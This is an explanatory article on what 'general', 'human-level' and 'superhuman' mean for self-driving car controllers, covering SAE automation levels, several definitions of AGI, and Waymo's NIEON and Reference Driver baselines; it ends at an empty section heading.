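# General and superhuman intelligence in machine controllers: what the labels mean for self-driving cars and what evidence would justify them

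## What is a driving controller, and what do narrow, general and superhuman mean?

A controller is a system that repeatedly turns sensor readings into actions to keep a process on course. Thermostats, aircraft autopilots and cruise control are examples. A self-driving car contains a far more elaborate controller, and some developers of these cars claim better results than human drivers. Commentators describe these controllers with words from the study of minds, such as "general", "human-level" and "superhuman". These words have different meanings, and a car may qualify for one without being close to qualifying for the others.

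### The control loop

A thermostat set to 20 °C is about the simplest controller. It measures the room's temperature, turns the boiler on if the reading is below 19.5 and off if it is above 20.5, then measures again. The boiler changes the room's temperature, which changes the next reading. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. The thermostat reads one number and has two possible actions. It does not need to predict future temperatures, because rooms cool slowly and half a degree of error harms nobody.

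Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, towards a pedestrian crossing 40 metres away, and a woman is walking towards the road. The car first senses the scene with cameras and, in many designs, radar and lidar (which measures distance with pulses of laser light). From the raw readings, the software estimates the state of the scene, for instance that the woman is three metres from the lane and moving at 1.4 metres a second. It then predicts that she will step into the lane in about two seconds if she keeps walking, and that the car will reach the crossing in just under three. Next it plans by choosing among the possible paths, in this case one that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and stops just short of the crossing. Finally, it acts by sending commands to the brakes. A tenth of a second later, the car is more than a metre further on and the whole sequence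 runs again. If the woman has stopped walking, the new estimate changes both the prediction and the plan.

The controller of such a car, together with its sensors, maps and on-board software, makes up its driving system. The hardest part of driving lies between sensing and planning. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) divides this part into perceiving the surroundings, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. It compares two scenes in which the sensors find much the same free road ahead. On a highway, beside a queue of traffic, the car may use the space. On a street with a waiting school bus, at the hour when lessons end, children may run out between the parked cars, and the legal speed may be too fast. The date also matters, because on a holiday there would be no children. According to the paper, human drivers still weigh such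 details better than machines.

### How developers build driving systems

According to Ullrich and colleagues, most developers split the loop into modules, such as perception and planning, each of which passes its results to the next through a fixed interface. Engineers can then test or replace one module without proving the whole system safe again. The weakness of this design is that it handles circular dependence poorly. What the woman at the crossing does next depends partly on whether the car slows down, so predicting her movement requires the car's plan, which itself depends on the prediction. The car can behave wrongly even when every value passed between modules is within its permitted range.

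A rival approach, called end-to-end, trains a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. This avoids hand-designed interfaces between modules, which could discard important details. In its pure form, though, the network produces no list of objects or predicted paths for engineers to check before the car moves, and Ullrich and colleagues expect such designs to increase existing concerns about safety and explainability.

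Driverless-taxi company Waymo's post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) rejects both extremes, reporting that many small modules become unmaintainable at scale and that the decisions of a pure end-to-end network are hard to trace. Waymo's own design has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar readings and serves immediate control. The slow part is a vision-language model, a large model trained on images and text that can describe and reason about a scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) says that both parts send their output to another component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

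A burning vehicle shows why the designers wanted both. The lane beside the fire may be physically clear, so geometry alone would let the car pass. The vision-language model can signal that there is a fire, prompting the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo also cites a police officer's hand signals at a collision as a case for the slow model. It says such models are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own.

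An independent layer of onboard software then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. It can do this because the main model produces explicit objects and road layouts alongside its learned internal numbers. The largest models do not fit on the vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their output, and those smaller ones drive. The car may therefore lack some of the large models' abilities. Both accounts come from Waymo, which sells the rides, and neither includes a count of how often the slow model or the checking layer changes what a car does.

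### The operating domain and the SAE levels

A driverless taxi works inside an operating domain, which is the set of roads, places, weather and hours that engineers designed its driving system for. Standards documents call this the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and a feature for one neighbourhood in good weather.

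The usual scale of automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level by the roles that the design assigns to the human user and the machine in the driving task, regardless of how well either performs them. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The level applies to whichever feature is running, so one car can operate at different levels on a single trip.

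At Level 3 the machine does the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system does all the driving inside a limited operating domain, and nobody has to be ready to take over. If a part fails or the car is about to leave that domain, the system brings the car to a safe state by itself. Level 5 removes the domain limit. In an older short wording, which Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces, Level 5 covers all road and weather conditions that a human driver can manage.

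SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), since replaced by a newer edition, gives examples that show its levels do not measure intelligence. In one Level 4 example, a parking valet, the owner gets out near a car park and the car finds its way to a space. A car can therefore reach Level 4 by driving round a car park at walking pace with nobody inside, while one that steers through city traffic for hours under human supervision stays at Level 2, even if its software recognises and predicts far more. The standard also excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel from the driving task. Level 5, too, describes who is responsible for driving and where, though it sounds closer to a measure of intelligence because its range is set by what human drivers can handle. Whether a machine could cover that range without general intelligence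 is disputed.

### Narrow or general, human-level or superhuman

Narrow competence is reliable success at one task or family of tasks, and it doesn't imply ability at anything else. General cognition is the ability to handle and learn a wide range of tasks, including ones the designers did not prepare for. Researchers have several competing ways to define it precisely.

How broad an ability is and how good it is are separate questions. Results are human-level if they match a stated human baseline on a stated task, and superhuman if they beat it. For driving, the baseline might be the average motorist, a sober and attentive one, or a professional, and a car could drive better than the average motorist but worse than the professional. Superintelligence means cognition far above the best humans across nearly all domains, so no result on a single task can establish it.

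Chess programs can be superhuman but narrow. The roboticist Rodney Brooks noted in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that dozens of programs running on laptops had higher rankings than any human had ever achieved. Yet they could not explain in general terms why a move was good, or teach a pupil except by playing against him. An ordinary motorist, by contrast, has general intelligence but is not superhuman at anything.

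### From performance to competence

An observer can record only a car's performance, such as where it stopped or turned. Competence is what the system could do, including in situations nobody has watched. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes the distinction from linguistics, where competence means the underlying knowledge and performance means its use on an occasion. A system can perform well without competence, or perform badly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who succeeds by cheating, without knowing the subject, and a student who knows the subject but fails from anxiety. A car that handles a junction well only because its engineers tuned it on that junction is like the student who cheats. A car that stops for a drifting plastic bag may have failed to recognise the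 bag, or may have recognised it and followed a cautious rule, and someone watching from the pavement can't tell which.

People nonetheless often infer competence from performance, and when they are judging other people, they are usually right. In a driving test, an examiner watches a candidate for perhaps forty minutes and sees her do things like stop for a pedestrian. If she passes, the state lets her drive for decades. The examiner doesn't check whether she can read a handwritten sign saying that the bridge ahead is down, or guess that a child may follow a ball into the road, because people who have the abilities the test covers usually have these too.

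Abilities that go together in a person may not go together in a machine. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a vision algorithm trained to pick out pedestrians need not contain any information about what the street signs around them say, whereas a human driver cannot separate what she knows about pedestrians from the rest of her knowledge. Brooks (2017) described the general mistake of seeing a machine perform a task and assuming it has the competence of a person who could do the same. In his example, a program able to label a photograph as people playing Frisbee had no chance of answering what shape a Frisbee is, but current vision-language models answer such questions easily. Inferring the broader competence from the one task is still a mistake, even when the machine happens to have it.

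*Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people expect questions that are hard for humans to be hard for an AI. ChatGPT and human volunteers answered 414 questions from a standardised school mathematics test, and other people were paid to predict which answers would be right. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and the humans 67%, but ChatGPT's successes had no correlation with how hard people found the questions, as the predictors had assumed they would. The predictors' average guess for ChatGPT was close, at 80%, but their question-by-question forecasts explained 0.2% of the variation in its results, compared with 39% for forecasts about humans. They assumed that one underlying ability determines every result, so that failing an easy question means failing the harder ones too. Participants in the experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023)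 also expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they did not.

The error can do more harm as machines improve. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people using an AI's answers to predict how well it would do elsewhere. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the cases people chose to give them. All of these experiments tested software on set tasks, not cars in traffic, so their numbers do not apply to driving. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, extend the warning to self-driving vehicles, but they support it with argument rather than measurements.

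For machines the inference is weaker, though it can be sound. *Just aware enough* (2026) gives a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, on which a model has a capability if, in appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and the success does not come from memorisation or a trick. In the crossing example, the car would have to succeed with many pedestrians, on streets for which nobody had specially tuned it. We would also have to discount any human help. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks claimed in 2024 that remote staff were helping driverless cars in San Francisco out of trouble every couple of minutes. He gave no source for the rate, but whatever help there was counts towards the service's performance, not the car's competence.

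Observers can also make the opposite mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both the habit of reading human traits into a machine and "anthropodenial", which means dismissing a machine's real capacity because it does not achieve it in a human way. An example would be denying that a car can track cyclists in fog because it does so with radar, which works differently from human sight.

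### Four claims about one car

Suppose a driverless taxi has worked for a year in one sunny city. Its records from that year can support the claim that it drives well in that operating domain. To claim that it drives better than people, we also need a human baseline from similar roads, hours and weather. Waymo says its own figures meet this requirement. Even if they do, the same car might be unable to drive safely in snow.

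"It could drive anywhere" means that the taxi is competent across the whole range of Level 5, most of which it has never entered. A system might meet that standard while driving slightly worse than an average person everywhere, so evidence that it can drive anywhere is not evidence that it drives better than people, or vice versa. "It thinks generally" is a claim about tasks beyond driving that the designers never had in mind, and a clean driving record provides very little evidence about those.

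General intelligence would not guarantee good driving either. The vision-language model in Waymo's cars covers the widest range of subjects of any system on board, but Waymo does not use it to steer.

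## What would make a controller's intelligence general?

A controller could drive in five cities without ever hitting anyone, breaking a traffic law or stranding a passenger, yet be unable to do anything else, such as drive in a sixth city, read a letter or play noughts and crosses. Whether its intelligence is general depends on the definition, and researchers have offered dozens. Four of them are developed enough to apply to this car. They are based on success across many environments, how efficiently a system learns, a grid of breadth and skill, and the abilities of an educated adult.

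### Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, the agent repeatedly receives an observation and a reward from its environment and then chooses an action. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. They point out that control theory uses the same model but calls the agent a controller and the environment a plant. A self-driving car fits this model easily. Sensor readings are the observations, steering and braking are the actions, and the reward might reflect progress towards the destination without a collision.

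Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The letter π (pi) stands for the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on all the agent's past observations, actions and rewards. The letter μ (mu) stands for one environment, a rule that produces the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight in the total. The sign Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over every such environment whose rules a computer could in principle calculate. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

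Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a full description of something on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

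Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits and weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that scores 0.99 in the 5-bit environment and zero in the others has a universal intelligence of 0.99 × 1/32, or about 0.03. A generalist that scores 0.6 in each has 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.24, which is nearly eight times as much. Even an agent that scored 0.08 in each would have a slightly higher universal intelligence than the specialist.

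The five-city controller would do worse than this specialist, because nobody could describe a city's traffic in 5 bits. Even if 100 bits were enough, and a real description would need far more, each city would have a weight of about one part in 10^30. Flawless driving there would add a negligible amount to the controller's score. In other environments, the controller would collect reward only by luck, like an agent acting at random.

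Legg and Hutter draw the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. They rank Deep Blue below a simple agent that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table and usually repeats whatever has worked best. By the same reasoning, that agent has more universal intelligence than the five-city controller, even though it would soon crash a car, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

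Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because K is not computable. An engineer could write a program that simulates the five cities and count its bits, but that gives only an upper limit on K. To be sure that no shorter program would do, she would have to try all the shorter ones. Some would run forever without producing anything, and no general method can tell in advance which ones. She could keep improving her estimate without ever knowing whether she had reached the true value. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

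The weights are disputed even in principle. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for reasoning in this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that intelligence involves making good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the definition. The razor is advice on what to believe when several explanations fit the evidence. A further argument is needed to show that an agent's success in a simple environment should count for more than its success in a complicated one, such as the roads a car drives on.

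The scores also depend on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter note that changing it shifts every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which will be small for any reasonable choice. But complexity is an exponent in the score, so a small shift can have a large effect. In the toy case, if the computer has a built-in command for the specialist's environment, that environment's complexity might fall from 5 bits to 1 while the other two rise to 4 and 5. The specialist would then score about 0.50 and the generalist about 0.36. No such change would put the five-city controller ahead unless someone chose the computer to favour those cities, but it could reverse the ranking of agents with closer scores.

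Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, add that such an abstract definition leaves out the resource limits that real systems face. A car has about a tenth of a second to choose an action, but the agent with the highest possible score, which Legg and Hutter call AIXI, is impossible to compute.

### Learning a lot from a little

An agent's universal intelligence depends only on what it does, not on how it came to do it. An agent whose makers had stored the best actions for thousands of simple environments would score as well as one that had worked them out. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, considers this difference central. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not as the skills themselves.

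To judge that efficiency, we need to know what knowledge was built into the system, which Chollet calls its priors. For a driving controller, these would include a map, the traffic code and any hand-written rules. Experience is what the system has since learned from, such as recordings of human drivers. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations it must handle differ from anything its preparation covered. On this account, a controller that learned to drive in an unfamiliar city from a few hours of practice, with little built in, would show far more intelligence than one that reached the same standard after its makers had filmed every street.

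This is why Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill. With unlimited training data, they can train the system on close equivalents of nearly every situation it will meet. With unlimited priors, they can work out the answers themselves and write them into the software. Either way, the system's good performance is almost no evidence of how it would cope with something new. Two controllers could have identical flawless records in the five cities, but if one had trained on a billion kilometres of recorded traffic and the other had taken forty hours of lessons, Chollet's measure would give them very different scores.

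It is hard to measure fairly how much experience someone needs to learn to drive. A seventeen-year-old may need only forty hours of lessons, but she starts them with seventeen years' experience of seeing, moving and guessing what people will do next. Counting only the lessons would leave out experience she relies on, while counting every waking hour since birth would include much that is irrelevant to driving.

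Chollet also explains why one skill reveals more about a person than about a machine. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a good player must have used a general ability to learn. A machine can play well without one, so no single task can demonstrate its intelligence unless that task is to learn many new tasks. He accepts that performance is the right measure when we only want the specified task done. This applies to the passengers of the five-city controller, who want to arrive safely and have no reason to care what it could learn.

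People can also easily mistake the foresight of a machine's engineers for the machine's own ability. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers. If a controller handles its first tram well because an engineer wrote a rule for trams, the engineer deserves the credit. A test of the controller's own ability needs a situation that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

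Chollet ranks generalisation in four degrees, from none to extreme. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because nothing in the game is uncertain. Local generalisation, or robustness, is coping with new examples of a familiar kind, as when a program trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is handling a whole category of tasks without further human help, including situations the system's creators couldn't have foreseen. Chollet puts Level 5 driving here, along with a domestic robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation is the ability to take on entirely new tasks in unfamiliar fields. In 2019 he knew of no examples of it except humans and possibly other animals, and he doubted that even the most advanced AI had reached broad generalisation.

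So a car that could drive anywhere would still be one level below what Chollet calls general intelligence. The five-city controller ranks lower still, and if its makers gathered so much data that hardly anything in those cities was new to it, it shows only local generalisation. City streets do produce events that nobody planned for, such as an escaped horse or a film crew staging a crash, and a controller that handled years of them flawlessly would give some evidence of flexibility. But that evidence would cover only five cities, and the controller's failure in a sixth would suggest that much of its skill came from the data its makers gathered.

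### A grid of breadth and skill

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by what a system can do, regardless of how it works or how it acquired its abilities. The paper takes the idea of graded levels from the SAE scale for cars, but its levels measure ability, and it grades autonomy on a separate scale.

"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems in a grid with five levels of performance above "No AI" and two columns for generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills. The grid's examples date from 2023.

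| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4 Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
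| 5 Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none yet |

The five-city controller clearly belongs in the narrow column, but its row is less obvious. The percentiles are based on adults who have the relevant skill, in this case people who can drive. Most of them get through a year without a crash, so a flawless year of ordinary mileage would not put the controller in the top 1%. A flawless record over more kilometres than anyone could drive in a lifetime would be a strong case for Level 5, Superhuman Narrow AI.

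Morris and colleagues expect that a car at SAE Level 5, which is fully autonomous, would probably count as Superhuman Narrow AI, though they admit in a footnote that the lower level, Virtuoso, is arguable. They prefer the higher level because the public may not accept such cars as safe until they outdo every human driver. That is a prediction about acceptance, and it doesn't establish how well the cars drive. Still, they classify even a car that can go anywhere as narrow, and on Chollet's ladder such a car also lacks general intelligence.

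Driving counts for very little in the general column of Morris and colleagues' table, which covers non-physical tasks. They say that physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required for it. They do require the ability to learn new tasks, and they also mention knowing when to ask a person for help. A car that stops and calls remote staff when it can't interpret a scene does something similar, though only on the road.

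To show that a system falls short of a given level of AGI, we need only find several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. For the five-city controller, these could include writing a letter and playing a board game. Showing that a system has reached a level is much harder, and Morris and colleagues offer no test for it. They leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass, though they guess that the share is very high but below 100%.

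The grid is also limited by having only two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the grid makes generality a yes-or-no matter. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), sets out five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. If the five-city controller learned to drive lorries, unload them and explain its route to the customer, it would be considerably broader but would probably still fall in the grid's narrow column.

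### The range of an educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to settle which tasks count by taking a list of abilities from psychology. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency in them. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

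The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
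| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores date from 2025 and don't cover models released since. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave only the same two totals.

The total can hide the complete absence of one ability. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to continually learn and retain new information. A system with full marks in the other nine abilities and zero for memory would score 90%, which sounds nearly complete, yet it couldn't remember today what it was told yesterday. Under the definition, only 100% counts as AGI, so the zero does rule the system out, but the total alone doesn't show why. The grid has a similar weakness because it requires a given standard on most tasks, and a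 system could meet that requirement while lacking one whole ability.

Suppose an examiner adapted the tests so that the five-city controller could take them without language, and gave it full marks for visual processing and speed. It would score 20%. Its real score would be lower, because visual processing includes generating pictures and video, and speed includes reading and writing. It might gain a point or so elsewhere, perhaps for planning.

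A driving controller gets no credit for what it does best, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. They want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. The underlying theory is less strict. One list of its broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces, has sixteen entries, including kinaesthetic and psychomotor abilities. Counting these would help a driving controller a little, but its range would still be far narrower than an educated adult's.

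Chollet had already given reasons to distrust this approach in 2019. Designers of intelligence tests assume that nobody has practised for them, but Chollet pointed out that AI developers can study the tests and prepare a system to pass. He would also leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing, and test only those that help a system learn new skills. In his view, full marks for mathematics might show only that the developers had trained the system heavily in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by specifying kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so that examiners can write new ones.

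A test also needs construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A memory test that works well on people may measure something else in a machine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a more recent Google DeepMind framework, argues that existing frameworks, including the earlier one, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

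### One system, several verdicts

These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) demonstrates this with a framework, DAF-AGI, that sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement. The grid by Morris and colleagues, the ten abilities and Chollet's learning efficiency each belong to a different family. Of the other two families, one counts performance on tasks and the other counts the replacement of human labour.

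Aguilera Briones considers the claim, common between 2023 and 2025, that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many individual tasks. The claim can be true if AGI is defined by performance on a chosen set of tasks. On the grid, the systems of the time were only Emerging AGI. They failed the test of ten abilities because of gaps in areas such as memory. They also failed under Chollet's approach, because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. Under the economic definition the answer was unclear, since nobody had shown that the systems could replace most workers. Newer systems might get different results, but those results could still depend on the definition used.

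Much of the claim's appeal comes from the ambiguity of comparing a system with a "well-educated adult". Beating such a person on selected tasks is much easier than matching them on everything they can do, and people who make the claim seldom say which they mean. A developer could use the same ambiguity to present a car as human-level by picking the parts of driving it does best.

Aguilera Briones fairly presents the reply from supporters of the claim: if a system already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, then requiring it to have the same kind of memory as that adult or solve odd puzzles only changes the standard after the system has met it. Aguilera Briones answers that this is an argument for choosing one definition over another, and that people should make it openly and disclose any stake they have in the verdict. The supporters' reply seems strongest when the question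 is about practical effects, since an employer deciding whether to buy a system has little use for its puzzle scores. It is weaker if people use the claim to predict what the system would do in situations nobody has tried.

Morris and colleagues argue that rival definitions can coexist as different levels on one scale. OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, roughly matches their Virtuoso level, and the view that chatbots were already generally intelligent in 2023 matches their Emerging level. This works for definitions that differ only in how much ability they require, but not for Chollet's, which would rate two systems with the same abilities differently if one had needed a thousand times as much training.

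Fletcher and Khan find more common ground, at least among researchers. Academic definitions repeatedly emphasise adapting, learning and transferring skills to new settings more than one impressive demonstration or a profitable product. The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a more radical proposal, which is to stop organising research around the term.

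DAF-AGI provides limited evidence. Aguilera Briones chose, sorted and scored the definitions alone, and acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether other people applying the framework would reach the same results. But the central point doesn't depend on the scoring. Anyone can read the published definitions and see that they measure different quantities, so more data about a system's abilities won't by itself settle whether it is AGI.

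The same thing happens with small changes to the five-city controller. If its makers installed GPT-5 beside the driving software so that passengers could chat with it, the car's score on the scale of ten abilities would rise from about 20% or less to at least 57%, and on the grid it could be classed with ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. Chollet would have little reason to change his opinion, since neither the chatbot nor the driving software would have become better at learning. If the controller instead had no chatbot but mastered a sixth city after a single afternoon's practice, Chollet would be much more interested, but its place on the grid would stay the same and its total across the ten abilities would hardly change.

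Without such changes, the controller's intelligence is not general under any of the four definitions. To qualify, it would have to do or learn things other than driving. Another ten years without an accident in the same five cities would not be enough.

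## What would make a controller superhuman or superintelligent?

People who call a car superhuman often don't say which human drivers they are comparing it with, although human drivers include both taxi drivers with thirty years' experience and drunk drivers.

### Better than which human?

The average driver is the easiest baseline to obtain, because public authorities already record crashes. But that average includes people who drive drunk, half asleep or while looking at a phone. A machine does none of these things, so it can beat the average without having any skill that a sober, attentive driver lacks.

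Some rules for self-driving cars set a higher standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, under *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State to write principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The government published a draft for comment in June 2026 and explained in its consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), that officials will use the principles to decide which vehicles may drive themselves on public roads. A United Nations working party adopted similar wording in January 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). UN News (2026) reported in June that the resulting regulation requires a car to match or exceed a competent human driver. A car that only matches such a driver meets either standard, so approval would not show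 that it is superhuman.

The phrase "careful and competent" also covers more than avoiding crashes. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, describe a car that finds its way through a busy multi-storey car park without hitting anyone but then stops across two spaces, which no one would call competent. They list ten characteristics of a careful and competent driver, including anticipation, patience and communication, and propose scoring cars on each in simulation. In one of their scenarios, a member of the public directs traffic after a collision. They left the pass marks to later work, so no one can yet use their framework to determine whether a particular car meets the standard.

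### An attentive driver in a computer

Waymo uses a baseline that it can calculate, a model called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. A conflict is a situation that will end in a collision unless somebody brakes or swerves hard. Waymo (2022) describes NIEON as an ideal human state. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, say that no real person drives at this level, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

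NIEON estimates when a watchful person would respond, based on how quickly the signs of danger build up. Waymo fitted these estimates to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. The model then simulates braking straight, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and keeps the one with the best outcome. Kusano and colleagues point out that this favours NIEON, because a real driver has to choose one manoeuvre without knowing how each would turn out.

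*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) used NIEON to judge Waymo's software. The study started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the 91 that had enough material. Waymo then put its simulated car in place of one of the drivers. It excluded roads its cars did not use and vehicles unlike its own, which left 72 crashes and 91 driver positions.

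In 52 of these positions, the original driver had made the first surprising move, such as running a red light. The simulated car never made that move, so it avoided all 52 crashes. In the other 39 positions, it had to respond to someone else's mistake. Another vehicle hit it from behind in three of these, and it avoided a crash in 20 by slowing early or keeping its distance. The remaining 16 required an emergency manoeuvre, and only these tested the car against NIEON.

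| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions is weak evidence by itself, but Waymo's car also had the lower injury risk in all six cases that NIEON failed to avoid. In each of them, another vehicle turned left across its path. All four authors worked for Waymo, and they ran the comparison entirely in Waymo's simulator. However, they assumed an unusually long processing delay for every part of the car's software, which put the car at a disadvantage.

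How much better than a human the car looks in these 16 conflicts depends on which human driver it is compared with. It looks vastly better than the original drivers, because it avoids 12 of the collisions and they all crashed. But the sample was built from fatal crashes, so it leaves out anyone in Chandler who escaped a similar conflict. The car avoids only two more collisions than NIEON does, and the study doesn't show whether it would outperform the best human drivers. NIEON never looks away, but it brakes and steers only as hard as typical drivers did in near-crashes, so a professional racing driver might avoid a crash that NIEON would not.

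The study also starts NIEON at the speed and position that Waymo's car had when the danger appeared, so it cannot show whether a careful person would have approached differently. In one case, the human driver who crashed had been travelling just below the speed limit, while NIEON started at the limit because Waymo's car had been travelling at that speed. NIEON failed to slow down in time and had a slightly higher injury risk than the original driver.

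In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact and that, according to Waymo, the child had minor injuries. The company used its older model to claim that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. That claim may be right, but it is about braking after seeing the child. A careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph outside a school.

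Waymo's newer baseline, the Reference Driver (ReD), is meant to fill this gap. Waymo (2026) says that it simulates a careful and competent driver who anticipates danger and can avoid entering a conflict. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD. The simulated driver in that paper predicts several possible futures, expects other people to obey traffic rules until they break them, and makes a new plan once enough surprising evidence builds up.

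Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to fit how people behave when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. With the same settings, the model also reproduced much of what people did in a driving simulator when a car failed to give way at a junction. This is good evidence that the model behaves like the people in those experiments, but neither it nor Waymo's use of the phrase "careful and competent" establishes whether those people were careful and competent in the sense the law intends.

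### Faster reactions without better thought

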